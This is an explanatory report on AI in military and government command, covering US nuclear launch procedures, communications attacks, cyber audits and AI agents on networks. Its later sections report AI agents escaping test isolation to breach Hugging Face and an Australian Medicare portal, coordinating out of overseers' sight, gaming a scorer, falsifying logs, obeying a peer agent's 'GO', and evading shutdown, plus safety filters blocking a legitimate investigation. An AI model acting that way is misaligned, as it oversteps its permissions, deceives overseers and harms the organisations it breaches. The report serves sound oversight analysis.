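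A commander's ability to refuse an AI recommendation depends partly on rank and law, but also on having another way to choose targets. If 20 people and a computer have replaced 2,000 people, the headquarters may no longer be able to choose targets without the computer. The commander can reject individual recommendations, but she cannot stop using the system without giving up most of her ability to fight. Her superiors can also discourage refusal, for instance by requiring a written reason for each rejection but not for approvals.

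At a Federation of American Scientists meeting in February 2026, a panellist argued that delaying a response to a possible nuclear escalation can help calm a crisis, because it leaves time for diplomacy through human channels. Participants thought that using AI to support nuclear decisions could carry extreme risks, and that using it for research and development was less risky.

### Advice that widens choices and buys time

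The same tools could improve a commander's judgement. Staff under pressure tend to settle on the first workable plan, and Lin suggests that AI may be worth using to offer commanders possible courses of action. If the general at the river had asked for the best argument against attacking, or for three plans that involved no shooting, she might have learned something her staff had missed. Disagreement between models and between runs would even be useful here, because she would be looking for a range of possibilities.

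AI could also give leaders more time. Suppose a government has 20 minutes to respond to an attack, and its staff need 12 minutes to work out what is happening. If software cuts the 12 minutes to four, the leader has 16 minutes to think instead of eight. This improves human command if the software's assessment is correct and the leader keeps the extra time. But the armed forces might use that time to launch sooner, and the 20 minutes may shrink if the enemy also speeds up. A strategy that treats AI adoption as a race makes both outcomes more likely.

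Several inexpensive measures would help preserve the commander's judgement. Officers could record their own assessment before they see the machine's, as every participant in the aircraft experiment had to. Kahn and colleagues cite research that found the designs that best reduce automation bias encourage people to question a system's output and verify it independently. For high-risk uses such as military decision support, the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends independent review, audit logs and human-factors testing, which examines how people behave when they use a system.

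Such tests should include plausible but wrong advice, given to tired officers in the middle of an exercise. A headquarters could then count how many of the errors its officers caught and how long they took. If they caught hardly any, the army would know that human review was adding very little, and it could slow the system down, restore some of the analysts or stop using the system for that task.

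## Sending orders and having them carried out

The general at the river approved an attack on the convoy, but her approval has no effect until the order reaches the gunners and they accept it as hers. A president's order to launch a nuclear strike, or a minister's order to shut down a power station, must also reach the people who carry it out and be accepted as genuine. Public sources describe this part of the chain best for American nuclear forces.

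### From the president to the launch crews

The American president has sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons. Senior officers advise the president, and their doubts about an order's legality may lead him to change it. But as the Congressional Research Service explains, neither they nor Congress can overrule him.

*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces a US president's order for a nuclear strike step by step. A military aide follows the president everywhere with the "football", a briefcase of about 18 kilograms that holds secure communications equipment and a book of prepared strike options. When the president wants to discuss those options, the officer in charge of the Pentagon's command centre opens a nuclear decision conference. The president can ask for a strike that isn't in the book, but in a crisis planners would have time to design only a small one.

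To give an order, the president must first prove his identity with the "biscuit", a plastic card bearing a random code that a machine at the National Security Agency generates daily. The card only identifies him and cannot launch anything, though people often call it "the nuclear codes". The command centre then converts his order into an Emergency Action Message of about 150 characters. The message contains the chosen plan, the launch time, codes that authenticate the order and codes that unlock the weapons. Officers could send it within a minute of hearing the president's decision.

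Launch crews open a locked safe, take out a sealed card and compare its codes with those in the message. If the codes match, they treat the order as genuine. Land-based missiles could leave their silos two minutes after the order arrives, and submarines could be ready to fire after about 15 minutes. Nobody can recall or disarm the missiles once they have launched.

Some of the best-known lapses in this procedure involve the president's card. Bill Clinton reportedly lost his for months. After a gunman shot Ronald Reagan in 1981, hospital staff threw away his clothes with the card still in them, and the FBI later recovered it from a bin. A stranger who found the card would still have needed access to the president's communications, so these lapses probably did more to hinder a real order than to help anyone forge one.

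### Keys, votes and coded locks

Nuclear forces use a two-person rule, which prevents anyone from carrying out a critical step alone. Each launch crew for the land-based missiles has two officers, who must turn their keys together. Five crews control a squadron of 50 missiles, and a launch needs "votes" from only two of them. As Knight-Boyle points out, the missiles could still be launched if three entire crews refused. On a submarine, a launch reportedly requires the captain and three other officers.

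The voting system reduces both kinds of error in the always/never problem. In an invented example, each crew independently fails to act on one valid order in ten and acts on one false order in a hundred. At least two crews would then act on a valid order 99.95% of the time and on a false order about 0.1% of the time. Neither figure holds in a common-cause failure, such as a fault in the network that connects the crews.

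Permissive action links are locks that prevent anyone from using a weapon without the right code. They are meant to stop thieves and disobedient crews. Borja (2020) notes in *Assessing Priorities towards Achieving Dependable and Secure Computing* that the people in a launch control centre do not hold all the codes they need to launch their missiles. They get the rest only when an order arrives.

Such a lock protects against a crew only if the crew does not know the code. Blair (2015), a researcher at Princeton, maintained that until 1977 launch crews had to set the unlocking panel for Minuteman missiles to eight zeros, and that they all knew this. The US Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used eight zeros to enable or launch a Minuteman. A secret eight-digit code would have been very hard to guess, with 100 million possible combinations, but if Blair was right, the lock gave no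 protection against the crews. Officers who worried more about a lost code than a disobedient crew would still have had a reason to choose one that was easy to remember.

### Reaching the forces

Borja lists telephone, satellite and radio networks that connect the president with the missile crews. If a launch control centre fails, another can take over its missiles. The Space Force has hardened its Advanced Extremely High Frequency satellites to keep working in a nuclear war. Command aircraft can replace the main command posts on the ground. One of them, the E-6B Mercury, can pass orders to submarines and bombers, and can launch land-based missiles if the missile crews are out of action.

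Submarines are the hardest to reach because seawater absorbs most radio waves. Very low frequencies penetrate some way below the surface, so navies transmit on them from huge antennas ashore or from aircraft that trail several kilometres of wire. One advantage of a message of only 150 characters is that it can be sent quickly over these channels, which carry little information per second. A submarine may not reply, because doing so might reveal its position, and the commander may therefore not learn whether the order arrived.

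In *Why nuclear weapons can be hacked*, a newspaper article reprinted in Gulf News, Blair describes a weakness in one of these routes. Military officials told him that in the mid-1990s the Pentagon had found a flaw that could have let hackers take control of a naval transmitter in Maine used to send launch orders to submarines in the Atlantic. The navy responded by telling crews not to accept an unexpected launch order unless they could verify it through a second source. This made a forged order much less likely to succeed, but an enemy could now stop a real one by blocking either source.

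### Blocking a true order and injecting a false one

An attacker may want to stop a real order from arriving or to make people obey a false one. Computer-security specialists call the first a loss of availability and the second a loss of integrity. The defences against the two attacks differ and sometimes conflict.

| What goes wrong | Effect on orders | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming: a strong radio signal drowns out the real one | Blocks true orders | Routes that use different frequencies or cables |
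| Intrusion: someone gets into the network | Can block true orders or inject false ones | Isolated networks, and codes stored elsewhere |
| A compromised supplier: equipment or software arrives with a hidden flaw | Can do either, in many places at once | Different suppliers for different routes, and inspection of parts |
| A forged voice or message | Injects false orders | Secret codes, or a call back to a known number |
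| A flood of plausible messages | Buries true orders | A quick check of each sender, and reserved lines |

Adding routes helps real orders get through but also gives false orders more ways in. Authentication can stop false orders, but it will also reject a genuine order whose code is damaged. Borja reports that when the Pentagon tested new terminals for its nuclear communications satellites in 2015, some emergency messages did not arrive and others arrived corrupted. A crew might reject a corrupted message, which would be the safe response to a forgery but could keep a real order from being carried out.

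A random code of eight letters and digits has about 2.8 trillion possible values, so a forger has almost no chance of guessing it and would do better to steal it, bribe someone who holds it or persuade a tired officer to skip the check. Authentication also doesn't protect against a mistaken order from the president. If false warning data convinces him that missiles are coming, his order to retaliate will pass every check.

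### The missiles at F.E. Warren

On 23 October 2010, the crews of five launch control centres at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with all 50 of their missiles. *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010) reports that the interruption lasted nearly 45 minutes. The centres take turns using a shared communication channel, and one had begun transmitting in the wrong time slot. Borja cites an analysis that traced the fault to a single loose circuit card.

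The crews received error messages and warnings that their launch facilities were down, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon cites hardware glitch in ICBM outage* (2010). Security forces spent several hours inspecting all 50 silos in case someone had broken in, and officials informed President Obama. The Air Force found no sign of an attack.

Accounts differ on how serious the outage was. Blair writes in his Gulf News article that the crews could not have fired the missiles or detected an enemy's attempt to fire them. According to Associated Press (2010), the Air Force said it had never lost the ability to launch. Both statements can be true, because an aircraft could still have sent the launch command by radio.

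That radio route also made the outage more dangerous. The ground centres normally transmit a continuous signal that stops the missiles from accepting launch commands from the aircraft, but this signal could not reach them during the outage. Someone would still have had to imitate a valid command, and there is no evidence that anyone tried. One loose card had caused a common-cause failure that affected both sides of the always/never problem, because it cut off the usual route for valid orders and removed a barrier to false ones.

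In 1998, a different loose card in the same type of computer had caused similar trouble. Investigators recommended changes, but the Air Force never made some of them. The official report on the 2010 outage concluded that the changes it had not made might have prevented the outage or made it shorter and less severe. In 2011, the Air Force spent more than $10 million on new software, equipment to detect jamming of the shared channel, and hardware to keep the cards in place.

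Obama ordered a wider search for weaknesses. Blair writes that investigators found internet connections through which hackers could have shut down the missiles' guidance systems, putting the missiles out of action for days or weeks. The cyber review's findings remain classified, so outsiders cannot confirm his account.

### Old equipment and its replacements

The Minuteman III missile has been on alert for 55 years, according to congressional testimony by Davis, of the Air Force command that runs it. Much of the equipment around it is also old, and Borja cites a 2016 audit that found the nuclear forces still using eight-inch floppy disks. Engineers keep many military systems "air-gapped", with no connection to the internet. Generals have argued that this age and isolation protect nuclear forces from hackers.

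This argument has some force. A hacker on another continent cannot reach a machine that has no network connection, and may struggle to find a similar computer to practise on. The president's identification code reportedly exists only on the physical card, so nobody can copy it from a computer.

But people carry data across air gaps. In 2008, malicious software spread through secret and top-secret Pentagon networks, probably because an authorised user had plugged in an infected USB stick. The Pentagon then banned USB drives on all its networks for more than a year. Floppy disks can also carry malware, and criminals used them to distribute ransomware in 1989. Borja adds that nobody designed these old networks to withstand modern attacks, and that technicians sometimes connect newer devices to them.

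The United States is now replacing much of this equipment. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that sustaining and modernising nuclear command and communications will cost $154 billion from 2025 to 2034. Gebara (2026) told Congress that the work was part of a complete renewal of the nuclear force, partly in response to rivals' advances in space and cyber weapons. New satellites will eventually replace the hardened ones, and the Air Force is buying new airborne command posts.

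The E-6B is harder to replace because it does two jobs, relaying orders to submarines and launching land-based missiles. Its successor, the E-130J, will do only the first. In December 2025 the Air Force announced a meeting with industry about a programme to take over missions that the E-6B now performs. The Navy is upgrading the E-6B to fly until 2038, which leaves time to develop a replacement, but the Air Force would have relied on this aircraft as its backup if it had needed to launch the missiles at Warren in 2010.

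New systems contain far more software, often from commercial suppliers. In February 2026, GAO reported that the Air Force and its contractor had not settled the software design for Sentinel, the Minuteman's successor. They have rescheduled its first flight for March 2028.

Commercial parts are cheaper and often work better, but their makers may use factories in several countries, and a hidden alteration is almost impossible to detect. Borja cites a 2018 inspection of programmes under Air Force Space Command, which found that officials had not followed some procedures for checking suppliers, including in the programme for the satellite terminals that had corrupted test messages. Commercial software also needs frequent updates, but the Air Force plans missile maintenance weeks or months ahead, so a known flaw could remain in a weapon long after companies have fixed it elsewhere.

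Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop described earlier thought that much of the American nuclear network was too old to run AI. They saw this as a chance to decide where AI should be allowed before the new equipment arrives. One proposal was to keep air gaps between systems so that AI agents could not spread.

### What official audits found

The public evidence on how easily someone could break into American weapons comes mainly from GAO. In 2018 GAO examined test reports for weapon systems under development and interviewed officials from nine major programmes. As HSToday summarised the findings, testers with fairly simple tools took control of systems and mostly went undetected. The causes included poor passwords and unencrypted communications. Programme officials still believed their systems were secure and dismissed some of the results as unrealistic.

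According to Borja, the auditors later confirmed that the study included nuclear weapon systems, but did not say which. The results do not show that the testers could have launched a missile or sent a false order. GAO believed that the Pentagon knew about only a fraction of the flaws, because it had not tested every programme and its tests did not cover the full range of threats.

A follow-up audit, GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021), found that testing during development had increased, but also that the contracts for three of five programmes had no cybersecurity requirements when awarded. A company has to deliver only what its contract specifies. GAO recommended that the Army, Navy and Marine Corps write guidance on including such requirements, and the Army did so in 2022. In May 2026, Navy officials said they expected to finish theirs, and to ensure that the Marine Corps had its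 own, by the end of fiscal year 2028, more than seven years after the recommendation.

The Pentagon has also cut posts at the office that tests weapons independently. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that the office's authorised civilian posts fell from 89 to 30 between May and June 2025, then rose to 45 by January 2026. Posts in its cyber assessment programme fell from ten to five, then recovered to nine. The office also reduced the number of weapon programmes it oversees from 265 to 173 in a year, for several reasons. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that some remaining staff now cover types of warfare outside their expertise. Fewer published faults would therefore be weak evidence that the weapons had become safer.

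### Conventional forces and civil agencies

An army brigade sends far more messages than a missile crew receives, many of them about routine matters such as fuel and ambulances, so nobody could check every one against a sealed card. The brigade also needs satellites for communication and navigation, and software to track where everyone is. In August 2026, GAO warned that a gap in the US Army's plans for new battlefield networks could leave soldiers without secure and reliable communications in a large war.

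Civil agencies depend even more on private companies. A health ministry may keep its staff list in a commercial cloud service and reach hospitals through a commercial telephone network. If the cloud service fails, the minister may still have a working telephone but no list of numbers to call. Thapa and colleagues warn that a compromise at a shared AI supplier, cloud provider or update service can affect organisations that appear independent. For example, one faulty update might take down the systems of both a ministry and the power company it regulates.

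Delaying updates leaves known flaws open. The WannaCry attack disabled parts of Britain's National Health Service through a flaw that Microsoft had already fixed, in computers that had not received the fix. But an agency that installs every update at once risks installing a bad one everywhere. Installing updates on a few machines first reduces that risk without leaving known flaws open for much longer.

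Civil officials are also easier to impersonate, because few of them have anything like the card of codes that a US president uses to prove his identity when ordering a nuclear strike. Software can imitate a person's voice from recordings, and there are many recordings of ministers. If an engineer gets a call in what sounds like a minister's voice, telling her to cut power to a district, she could check by calling back on a number she already has. But this works only if the telephones work and she is willing to delay even when the minister is angry.

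An attacker can also keep real messages from getting through by sending many fake ones, without forging an order. Suppose five officials in a crisis room can each handle ten calls an hour. Hospitals and police make 20 genuine calls in an hour, and an attacker's software adds 200 plausible emergency calls from invented people. The officials can answer only 50 of the 220 calls, and if they take them as they come, only four or five of those they answer will be genuine.

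The officials can fix this if genuine callers have a password that takes 15 seconds to check. One official could screen all 220 calls in 55 minutes, leaving the other four ample time for the 20 genuine ones. But the agency would have to issue the passwords beforehand, and a frightened hospital manager who had forgotten hers might not get through.

### When two kinds of attack look alike

Nuclear and conventional forces share some equipment, so an attack on one can look like an attack on the other. The nuclear-policy scholar James Acton has studied this problem, known as entanglement. The hardened satellites carry messages for both forces. Some radars that warn of nuclear attack also support missile defences. The B-52 bomber flies both nuclear and conventional missions, according to a GAO audit of its modernisation.

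An enemy in a conventional war might jam a satellite to stop ships and ground forces from coordinating. If the satellite also carries nuclear orders, officials in Washington would see that channel fail, as it might just before a nuclear strike. They would have to decide whether to disperse bombers or prepare to launch while they still could. The enemy might then interpret those precautions as preparations for an American first strike.

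A computer intrusion can be even harder to interpret, because a spy and a saboteur may enter by the same route and look at the same files, and the defender can tell which it is only once something is damaged. An AI agent sent to disrupt army supplies might spread to a shared terminal without the attacker realising that nuclear forces also use that terminal. No such case is publicly known.

American officials have said that an attack on their nuclear command system would be highly escalatory. This warning may deter an enemy who knows which systems it covers, but that is hard to know because of secrecy and because nuclear and conventional forces share satellites. Some planners might see an advantage in sharing satellites, since an enemy who fears nuclear retaliation may leave them alone. But the satellites are also an attractive target for an enemy losing a conventional war, so relying on his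 restraint would be risky. Separate satellites would make an attacker's intentions clearer but would be very expensive.

### Weapons that lose contact

A pilot who loses contact can use her judgement, but the designers of an uncrewed aircraft, ship or vehicle have to choose in advance what it will do if it loses contact.

| Response to a lost link | Advantage | Disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| Return to a chosen place | The owner gets the weapon back | An enemy can end the mission by jamming |
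| Wait for contact | Humans may regain control | The weapon is exposed and may run out of fuel |
| Continue the mission | Jamming does not stop the attack | Humans cannot cancel it |

The best choice depends on what the weapon is doing. A surveillance drone can usually turn back without much loss, but a missile seconds from its target may do more harm by turning away than by continuing. A designer can also combine responses, for example by having a drone wait ten minutes and then return.

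Continuing the mission after losing contact is the hardest choice to reconcile with human command. An attack drone on a 40-minute flight might lose contact after ten minutes, and its government might agree to a ceasefire ten minutes later. If the drone continues, it will strike 20 minutes into the ceasefire, although everyone in the chain of command wants it to stop. A nuclear missile always poses this problem after launch, because its crew cannot recall it even with perfect communications.

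Jamming gives armies a strong reason to prefer weapons that can keep working when they lose contact with their operators. Participants in the Federation's workshop expected that AI might eventually help forces operate where communications have failed. A drone that could recognise its target on its own would be harder for both the enemy and its owner to stop. Owners can limit the harm by setting boundaries before launch, such as a permitted area and a time after which the drone must abandon the attack.

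### What AI adds to an attack

In *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025) advised governments to prepare for AI systems that could plan and carry out cyberattacks, though the timing and exact capabilities were still uncertain. Thapa and colleagues describe how AI can help an attacker study a target, deceive its staff, adapt malicious software and coordinate the stages of an attack. This makes attacks cheaper, lets less skilled people carry them out and gives defenders less time. The AI-assisted spying operation that Anthropic reported in 2025 showed some of this in practice.

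An invented example shows the effect of scale. If each attempt to enter a network has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding, a human team that makes 50 independent attempts has about a 5% chance of getting in, while software that makes 5,000 has about a 99% chance. But if every attempt fails for the same reason, such as the network having no outside connection, more attempts don't help. The attacker would then need a different approach, such as getting malware in on an employee's USB stick.

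AI could also help attackers by making them faster. Defenders who need six hours to notice an intruder and disconnect the affected machines will stop him if he needs ten hours to reach anything important. If AI cuts his time to two hours, they will be too late. Automatic disconnection could restore their advantage, but it would also let an attacker cut off a headquarters by triggering a false alarm.

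Researchers often measure an AI system's hacking ability on a cyber range, an imitation network built for tests. A command network differs from most ranges in several ways:

- Designers of a range usually make sure that a way in exists, whereas a real network may have none that an outsider can reach.
- Many ranges have no human defenders who watch for intruders and change their defences.
- An attacker who enters a nuclear network would still lack codes that exist only on paper.
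- An AI system can often retry a test, but a failed attack on a real network may alert its owners.

A system that succeeds on a range has therefore shown skill, but it might not be able to break into a hardened command network. Failure on a range does not prove that a real attack would fail either, because a hostile state might have stolen passwords, help from an insider or months to prepare. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, acknowledges a similar difficulty with weapons. Physical ranges cannot fully imitate combat, and testers have to check simulations against physical tests before relying on them.

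The officials who dismissed GAO's evidence in 2018 were right that tests never match a real attack exactly, but their testers had used simple tools on actual weapon systems. An AI system that could do only what those testers did, but to hundreds of systems at once, would already be a serious threat to any command network with the same basic faults.

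## AI agents inside government and military networks

An AI agent that staff have installed on a command network already has an account, a password and permission to use other software, so it does not have to find a way in as an outside attacker would. It could disrupt command by misusing that access, even without a hostile state behind it.

An army headquarters might put an AI agent in charge of supplying its brigades. The agent would read requests for fuel and ammunition, book lorries, rewrite the road timetable and send instructions to depots. If it took 3,000 actions on a busy night, and two officers could each check 20 actions an hour, they would check 320 in an eight-hour shift, or about 11%. If the agent started sending fuel to the wrong valley, the lorries would probably leave before either officer checked the instruction.

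The officers can switch the agent off, but this would also halt supplies until people rebuilt the schedule by hand. The depots stopped keeping their own timetables months ago, and 200 lorries are already on the road. The commander therefore has a strong reason to wait for more evidence before using her authority to switch the agent off, and it keeps working while she waits.

### Error, excess of authority and resistance

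An agent makes an error when it stays within its permissions and causes harm anyway, as Amazon's Kiro apparently did in December 2025. It exceeds its authority when it takes access that nobody granted, even if it is still working on its assigned task. It resists deliberately when it acts to prevent people from correcting it or switching it off.

Fuel delivered to the wrong valley might be the first sign that an AI agent has made an error, exceeded its authority or resisted human control, and each calls for a different response. After an error, staff can correct the instructions, repair the damage and perhaps put the agent back to work. If an agent has exceeded its authority, they also have to cancel its credentials and search for anything else it reached. If an agent is resisting control, staff cannot trust its reports and need a way to stop it that does not pass through any system it can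 alter.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that researchers have already documented AI systems circumventing shutdown mechanisms to continue a task. The meaning of such findings is disputed, because a model that disables a shutdown script may be trying to keep running, or it may have conflicting instructions to finish the task and to stop, and only be following the first.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

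In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI had left out some of the safeguards it applies for customers, and it meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. Agents stuck on their tasks found flaws in a shared internal service, then used the service to reach the internet and leave messages for other agents.

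OpenAI let outside researchers examine what the agents did. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI models, counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to trick the automated scorer into passing them, although OpenAI had never switched on the check they were trying to get round.

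According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, gained administrator-level control of one cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with the company's public models and datasets.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, through software that uses a language model to sort security alerts. It removed the intruder, rebuilt the affected machines and announced the breach on 16 July, without knowing which model had powered the attack. OpenAI's alarm came on 19 July, eight days after the break-in began, and by then agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI began stopping the tests that day and linked them to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July. The attack had faded a week earlier, partly because many of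 the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish.

OpenAI had earlier chances to intervene. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which responders traced to the test, but the on-call staff advised against stopping the test because they saw no need. The shared service failed on 4 July. After finding that agents had taken control of it, staff shut it down, repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that the agents were cooperating, and by 8 July the agents had built a new message board.

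These failures happened in a company that had several weeks' warning and both the legal right and the technical means to stop the agents. The people who saw the warning signs either did not understand them or did not tell those who could act. A headquarters with a working off switch could fail in the same way.

The agents also had trouble telling a real order from a false one. OpenAI describes one agent that recognised an action against Hugging Face as unauthorised and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission to continue. A launch crew would have checked the message against a sealed card, but the agent accepted an order from a peer with no authority to give one. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

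The agents clearly exceeded their authority by the distinction above, but the evidence of resistance is weaker. They researched ways to alter the records of their own actions, and METR found successful, small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. They were trying to deceive a scorer, and METR does not describe them as trying to avoid being switched off, though a falsified log would mislead an officer whatever the agent's motive.

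METR's researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises and focused on the week of 7 to 13 July. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts and said the agents were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential material from what the researchers published. The researchers did not verify OpenAI's own report, so the account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI alone, though a company has little reason to invent such mistakes.

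Reviewing the attack by hand would have taken far longer than carrying it out. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events, most of them presumably over a single weekend. A person spending one minute on each would need about 283 hours, or seven working weeks. Hugging Face used AI to do the analysis in hours.

### Government websites

A few weeks earlier, an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government system while researching medical spending, a task unrelated to hacking. The agent failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then broke into a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance programme. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

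Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from emails and text messages that the government later gave to parliament.

| What happened | Date in 2026 | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI has recorded the breach internally | 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 10 September | 83 |
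| The agency's security staff see the email | 11 September | 84 |
| The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 15 September | 88 |
| The prime minister's office learns of it | 19 September | 92 |

OpenAI caused most of the delay. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before sending its email. The email then went to an inbox for tips from the public, where nobody read it for almost 36 hours. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that investigators would look into why government systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

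Ministers called the damage minor, and the evidence supports them. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* describes the portal as an old, standalone system that mostly served researchers. That also made it easy to shut down. Officials discussed the effects of taking it offline and did so the same day. This would have been much harder if hospitals had needed the portal to treat patients.

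The term "rogue agents" covers several kinds of incident in the United States, and Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up* describes three. OpenAI's agents read public information by unintended routes on two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. An agent obtained public Census Bureau data with a developer's credentials that it had found online. The research group Transluce also found signs that an agent, apparently OpenAI's, had made a crude and unsuccessful attempt to hack an Education Department site. OpenAI found the first two incidents while reviewing its agents' past behaviour. It has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about unintended actions by its agents.

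Anthropic similarly disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured security tests dating back to April, and that a harmful software package from one model had run on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The company told the Australian inquiry that it knew of no such incident involving an Australian government website.

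The agents in these incidents reached company servers, a statistics portal and public websites. None of this is evidence that an AI agent has had access to military command, and a launch network with codes on paper would be a very different target. The incidents are more informative about supervision. In the Australian case, the developer took almost eight weeks to find and record what its agent had done, and the government that owned the system did not notice.

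### Who controls a model in military use

A headquarters that relies on an AI model also relies on the company that makes it. The developer can train the model to refuse certain tasks, change it in an update or add filters that block some requests. If the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer can cut off access. A copy on the army's own machines is safer from sudden withdrawal, but it still has any restrictions the developer trained into it, and it will become outdated without updates.

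Government and military users can also lose access to a model through events they don't control. The cloud provider may have an outage. A government can ban a supplier, and a court can suspend or reinstate the ban.

Hugging Face met one of these restrictions when its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, which meant submitting large numbers of real attack commands. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The providers had written a sensible general rule and did not foresee that it would obstruct an investigation like this one. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on their own machines. Hugging Face now advises defenders to have such a model checked and ready before an incident.

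### The Pentagon and Anthropic

This dependence became a legal question in 2026, in a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In later negotiations, it sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, but the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). After the talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws meant to protect military systems from enemy sabotage or infiltration. Anthropic was the first American company to publicly receive that label.

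The Justice Department argued in court that Anthropic's restrictions could leave the Pentagon uncertain about how it could use Claude and might disable military systems during operations. It said the government acted because Anthropic refused contract terms, not because of its opinions. *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, quotes Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche as saying that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company".

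Anthropic replied that the government was punishing it for its views on AI safety, violating its right to free speech, and had given it no chance to contest the designation. It also said that the facts did not support the designation and that the military had previously praised Claude.

Courts have reached different conclusions about the two designations. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco held one unlawful. She found that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic and had no "articulable basis" to believe the company would sabotage its model. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

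Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had reasonably feared Anthropic might change Claude's design to prevent uses the department considered necessary and within its contract. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority accepted that the company might have noble intentions and did not dispute Lin's conclusions, because the law they were applying did not require a bad motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

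As of late September 2026, both rulings stood. The Pentagon had been removing Claude from its work since earlier in the year. The appeals court allowed the Pentagon to continue and to stop contractors from using Anthropic's products on defence work, but its ruling did not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. The court appears to have delayed the ruling's effect, and Anthropic was considering a further appeal.

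The majority and the dissent disagree about whether a supplier that openly refuses certain uses endangers its customer as a saboteur does. The difference matters greatly in planning a battle, because a commander who knows that a model will not select targets by itself can give that job to someone else, but she cannot plan around a change she does not know about. Hugging Face's experience partly supports the Pentagon's side, because even a well-meant restriction can block legitimate work at a bad moment. It doesn't show that Anthropic would have altered Claude during an operation, a fear for which Lin found no basis.

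Changing suppliers would settle the dispute over permitted uses but leave most of the dependence in place. A company that accepts "all lawful purposes" can still issue a faulty update, suffer an intrusion or go bankrupt. A customer that demanded a model without any safeguards would also face more risk from the model itself. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT customers. Those safeguards are not the same as a ban on autonomous weapons.

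### Removing a model in the middle of a crisis

A hypothetical headquarters receives 40 intelligence reports an hour. Its staff can process 60 an hour with a language model but only 15 without it. One night the headquarters has to remove the model, and installing a replacement takes eight hours. Unread reports accumulate at 25 an hour, reaching 200 by morning. Because new reports keep arriving, staff using the replacement reduce the backlog by only 20 an hour and need another ten hours to clear it, so the headquarters is behind for 18 hours in total. If it had kept enough trained people to process 30 reports an hour by hand, the backlog would have reached 80 and the delay would have lasted 12 hours.

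The reason for the removal also matters. If the supplier has withdrawn a sound model, the staff lose speed but can rely on the work it has already done. If they suspect that someone has tampered with the model, its summaries from last week are still in their files, and other officers have built plans on them. Staff then have to find and check those summaries when the headquarters has the least time to spare. This would be close to impossible if they had not recorded where they used the model. Thapa and colleagues call unapproved or undocumented use "shadow AI". It also makes removal itself harder, because a commander may not know that her staff are using the model.

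A second model from a different company would shorten the gap. It would need the same data access and security clearance, and the staff would have to practise with it. It might also give different advice on the same facts, as the crisis experiments with language models suggest, so the plan recommended to the commander could change overnight without any change on the battlefield.

She may have less drastic options than removing the supply agent entirely. She could let it keep reading requests and proposing timetables but revoke its power to send instructions, which people would then issue themselves. The lorries would still run, though late. This works only if engineers have built the agent so that staff can withdraw one power without disabling the others.

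### Limiting what an agent can do

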